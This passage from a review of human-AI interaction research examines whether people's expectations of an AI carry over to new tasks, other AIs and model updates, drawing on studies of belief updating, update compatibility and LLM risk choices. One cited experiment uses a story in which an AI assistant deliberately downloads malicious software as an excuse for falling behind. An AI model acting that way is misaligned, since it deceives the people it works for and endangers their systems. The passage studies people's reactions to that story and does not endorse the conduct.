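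2. A new task with the same AI: they predict how well it corrects grammar.
3. A new decision domain: they predict a different sort of behaviour, such as how much of their money the AI would bet, instead of whether its answers are right.
4. A new or updated model: they predict the AI's answers after an update, or those of another company's AI.

People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Someone who had learned how GPT-4o shares 100 tokens with a stranger could have predicted how it would share 300, but would have been wrong to expect the same generosity in the prisoner's dilemma, where it usually defected.

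Repeating an intervention in several domains does not test transfer. Cabrera and colleagues tried behaviour descriptions with hotel reviews, satellite images and birds, and Mozannar and colleagues tried their lessons with traffic lights and exam questions, but both provided separate help for each task. Such studies can show that a method works on more than one task, but not that learning about an AI's mistakes with reviews helps anyone predict its mistakes with birds. To test that, researchers would have to teach half of the participants about one task and ask everyone to predict the AI's work on another.

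Teaching people what to expect from an AI on one task could make their predictions about another task worse. People who learn that an AI is excellent with pictures, and then expect the same of its grammar corrections, may predict the quality of those corrections less accurately than people who learned nothing. Most of the available experiments measure whether expectations carry over, not whether predictions become more accurate.

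### Beliefs that follow users from task to task

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked what 240 US participants expected of one AI as they judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials.

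On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants carried some of their expectations from one task to the next. Expecting accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting expectation 3 to 4 points higher in the next. At that rate, if one person finished the picture questions expecting 85% accuracy and another finished the grammar task expecting 40%, their expectations would be about 14 to 18 points apart when they started the trip-planning task, even though both would be using the same AI.

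Part of this link may come from people who expect a lot of any AI. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. People with high general trust would tend to finish one task and start the next with high beliefs even if they carried nothing over. Because the tasks came in random order, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task provides better evidence of carryover. It also predicted the next starting belief, but only when the analysis left out what participants had come to believe. This fits the idea that results in one task changed people's beliefs, which they then took into the next.

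Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of beliefs between tasks as irrational, because the AI's accuracy in one task had no bearing on its accuracy in another. But participants could not know that. A user who has only seen an AI do one job badly has some reason to expect less of it elsewhere, since it may be bad at other tasks too. Carrying a belief over helps when an AI's accuracy is similar across tasks and hurts when it differs, as it did here by as much as 60 points.

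The effect on delegation was probably small. When belief was 10 points higher, the odds of delegating were about 17% to 20% higher, so the 3 or 4 points that carried over would raise the odds by only 5% to 7%.

Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared the revisions with Bayes' rule by treating a starting belief as a number of imagined earlier results. After each new result, the belief should change by

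$$\frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if the AI was right on trial $t$ and 0 if it was wrong, $m_{t-1}$ is what a Bayesian would have believed just before, and $n_0$ is the number of earlier results that the starting belief is worth. To estimate $n_0$, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 80%, and would move to 82% or 73%, is reasoning as if they had already seen 8 successes and 2 failures.

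Suppose this person then sees the AI get 4 answers right and 6 wrong. Together with the imagined results, that makes 12 successes in 20, so by Bayes' rule the belief should fall from 80% to 60%. Participants moved about half as far as the rule prescribes, which would put this person at 70%.

The figure of one half is approximate. The estimated rate was 52% under the strictest checks on people's answers to the hypothetical questions, which left only 3,430 revisions, and 47% to 49% under looser checks. Random errors in those answers would also make people look slower than they were.

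Ten results leave people with the wrong expectation partly because people learn slowly, but also because of what they believed at the start. If the AI gets 3 of 10 grammar questions right, even a perfect Bayesian with the same starting belief as the person who starts at 80% would end at 55%, far above the true 30%. The person, learning at half that rate, would end at about 68% and then carry part of that error into the next task.

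### Separate records for each task

Publishing separate figures for each task seems an obvious way to prevent such spillover. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a similar approach with 611 people. Participants played a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, they read that wind mattered a lot and temperature not at all. They had to work out the rule for the hard crop themselves.

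Before making any predictions, participants saw 20 of an AI's earlier predictions for each crop, with its errors shown in separate tables and graphs. They then practised ten times with feedback. In ten paid rounds, they decided for each crop whether to use their own prediction or delegate to the AI without seeing its answer.

Some participants had an AI that was as accurate as possible on both crops. Others had one that was equally good on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one. Errors on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy crop from 46% to 35% when the crops' water needs varied slightly at random in every round, and from 52% to 41% when random variation was rare but large. On the easy crop, the AI was off by about 3 units on average and participants by 8 or 9. Each participant's bonus came from one randomly drawn paid round, with up to 35 coins for a prediction. When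 the draw fell on an easy-crop prediction they had made themselves, participants earned about 6 coins less on average than if they had delegated it.

Participants also estimated the AI's accuracy on each crop. When random variation was small and constant, failures on the hard crop made the AI's advantage on the easy crop seem smaller. When variation was rare and large, these failures had no detectable effect on the estimates, yet delegation fell just as much. Some people may therefore know an AI's record on a task and still rely on it less because of its mistakes elsewhere. In that case, a card with separate figures could correct users' predictions without correcting their reliance.

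Failures on the easy crop could instead increase delegation of the hard one, perhaps because the AI's skill at the hard crop stood out more when it was bad at the easy one. So a general warning that users trust an AI too little after seeing it fail on another task would not suit both situations.

Similar effects seem to occur with a working language model. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) had people write one advertisement for the charity WWF in English and one in Spanish, with an AI assistant's help. Those who started in Spanish, the language in which such models tend to be weaker, used the assistant less when they switched to English.

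Practice might explain this, since someone who has written one advertisement may need less help with the next. But the researchers also found moderate evidence that people who started in English used the Spanish assistant more, the opposite of what practice would produce. The difference in use had no effect on how persuasive the advertisements were. The experiment did not require anyone to predict the quality of the assistant's next suggestion.

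*Mind the Gap!* also describes an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people decided how much to trust an AI on unfamiliar material by how well it had done on familiar material. This may be the best users can do when they can check only the familiar material, but it works only if the AI's skill on one is related to its skill on the other.

### From one AI to another

People also apply what they learn about one AI to others. Biswas and colleagues report that in *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

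People seem to generalise more readily about AIs than about other people. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which more than 3,000 participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure affected opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure affected opinions of other people.

Manoli and colleagues studied moral judgements. In their second experiment, 684 people read a story about an assistant called Ezal, described as either an AI or a human. Ezal either deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work, or downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely AIs and humans in general were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law against orders.

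| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour by one member | After immoral behaviour by one member |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The AI's misdeed clearly raised the rating for AIs, while the human's had no detectable effect on the rating for humans. The researchers call this a double standard, but participants still thought AIs less likely to act immorally than humans. People also know thousands of humans and few AIs, so one example should change their view of AIs more. In the first experiment, which had 720 participants and compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants, spillover from one assistant to its whole group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

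These ratings resemble predictions, but nobody could check them, because the story was invented and "AIs in general" covers systems that behave very differently. The experiments show that people generalise from one AI to others, but not how much of this generalisation is mistaken. They suggest that a developer's list of one product's failures could lower expectations of other products to which it doesn't apply. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warning about ChatGPT slightly lowered trust in chatbots in general.

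### Updates that break users' expectations

A user may also learn an AI's weaknesses correctly and then lose the benefit when the developer changes the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor, unaware of the change, may accept advice that a new user would have checked.

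To measure how much of an AI's earlier competence an update preserves, the researchers define a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1, but a high score does not guarantee that users will be safe. Suppose the old version was right about 950 of the doctor's 1,000 patients, and the new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients whom the old version got right. The update scores 930/950, or 98%, yet all 20 errors are in cases the doctor has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for an individual user. An update is compatible with a person's mental model if it introduces no errors where that person trusts the AI.

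They tested the effect of updates in a game in which crowdworkers sorted objects on an assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting would have earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

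After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. The compatible update raised workers' scores, but workers with the incompatible one scored lower than they would have with no update, because they had to learn a new pattern.

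Under these payments, an outdated mental model can cost a worker most of their earnings. Suppose a worker knows exactly which 20 of every 100 objects the old Marvin gets wrong and earns $3.20 by accepting its answers on the other 80. If the new Marvin gets only 15 wrong, but all 15 are among the 80 that the worker accepts, the worker makes $2.60 on the remaining 65 and loses $2.40 on the errors, for a total of 20 cents. Learning the new pattern perfectly would raise earnings to $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update.

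Ordinary retraining can change many of a model's answers. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital or unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Accuracy improved every time, but the new versions got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training preserved more of the old versions' correct answers. The first gains reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it more.

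The game compared different updates but did not vary how they were announced. A notice listing the kinds of object on which Marvin had become worse might have spared workers most of the relearning. Running the game with and without such a notice would directly test whether disclosure can keep users' predictions accurate when a model changes.

### How choices change between releases

An update can change what an AI prefers, making users' predictions wrong even on questions with no right answer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions that psychologists had used to study human biases to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Six questions were about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

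One pair of preference questions concerns risk. In the first, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, a person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

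On preference questions, newer models tended to answer more like humans. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On belief questions, newer models tended to be more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Larger models showed much the same pattern compared with smaller models of the same generation.

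The correction users need may therefore depend on both the domain and the release. Someone who expected human-like choices would have predicted Claude 3 Opus's answers to these preference questions more accurately than Claude 2's. Someone who expected human errors would have predicted Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to belief questions less accurately than its predecessor's. A notice that a new release is more human-like, or less so, would have misled users about one kind of question.

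The instructions a model receives can also change its answers. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions. On three questions about risk, giving the models a summary of human biases to avoid lowered that share by about 29 points. A company that builds a product on a model may add instructions that users never see, so a disclosure about the underlying model may not describe the product.

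Bini and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3, and the trend has not held for all later models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.1, and 360 people in the US to choose between pairs of gambles. They wrote new gambles that resembled classic ones, to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers.

The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation with a perfect payoff maximiser was between 0.86 and 1 for the best-known reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational models. Neither group chose much like the human participants, whose highest correlation with any of the best-known models was 0.42. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in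 mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the two groups.

A user who switches from one kind of model to the other could therefore be badly wrong about how the new one will behave, even within one company's products. In He and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o staked 12 of 100 tokens on a bet with a 35% chance of tripling the stake. That bet returns an average of 1.05 tokens per token staked, so staking all 100 maximises the average payoff. If a reasoning model treated this bet the way reasoning models treated the gambles in Ge and colleagues' study, it would stake all 100, and a user who expected GPT-4o's caution would be off by 88 tokens.

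A payoff maximiser would also be much easier to describe. If users were told that the model picks the option with the higher average payoff, they could predict its choices in gambles they had never seen. The conversational models would need a longer description, because their choices changed with the order of the options, whether the question mentioned gains or losses, and whether the models had to explain their choices. However, the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and nobody has tested whether people could apply the one-sentence description.

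### Interventions and the four tests

The table compares the main interventions on the four tests. A dash means that none of the studies discussed above ran the test, though others may have. Debiasing training carried over to some problems it had not covered, but the table leaves it out because its participants were not predicting an AI.

| Intervention | New cases of the same kind | New task, same AI | New decision domain | New or updated model |
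|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards and labels | – | – | – | – |
| Accuracy figures and records | Higher figures increased reliance: Yin and colleagues | Errors on one crop reduced reliance on the AI for another, despite separate records: Erlei and colleagues | – | – |
| Warnings | General warning had no detectable effect on persuasion: DiGiuseppe and Robison | – | – | Partisan warning about ChatGPT slightly lowered trust in other chatbots: DiGiuseppe and Robison |
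| Behaviour descriptions | Better predictions on some subjects, worse on others: Stringham and colleagues | – | – | – |
| Selected examples | Better predictions on one of two tasks: Lage and colleagues | – | – | – |
| Explanations | Little or no gain for people: Hase and Bansal, Hong and Roth | – | – | Another model's explanation helped AI predictors almost as much: Mayne and colleagues |
| Outcome feedback | More reliance, uncertain gain in accuracy: Ahn and colleagues | Beliefs carried over between tasks with different accuracies: Biswas and colleagues | – | Workers had to relearn after an incompatible update: Bansal and colleagues |
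| Choice feedback | Better predictions: Chandrasekaran and colleagues; little apparent learning: Arora and colleagues | – | – | – |
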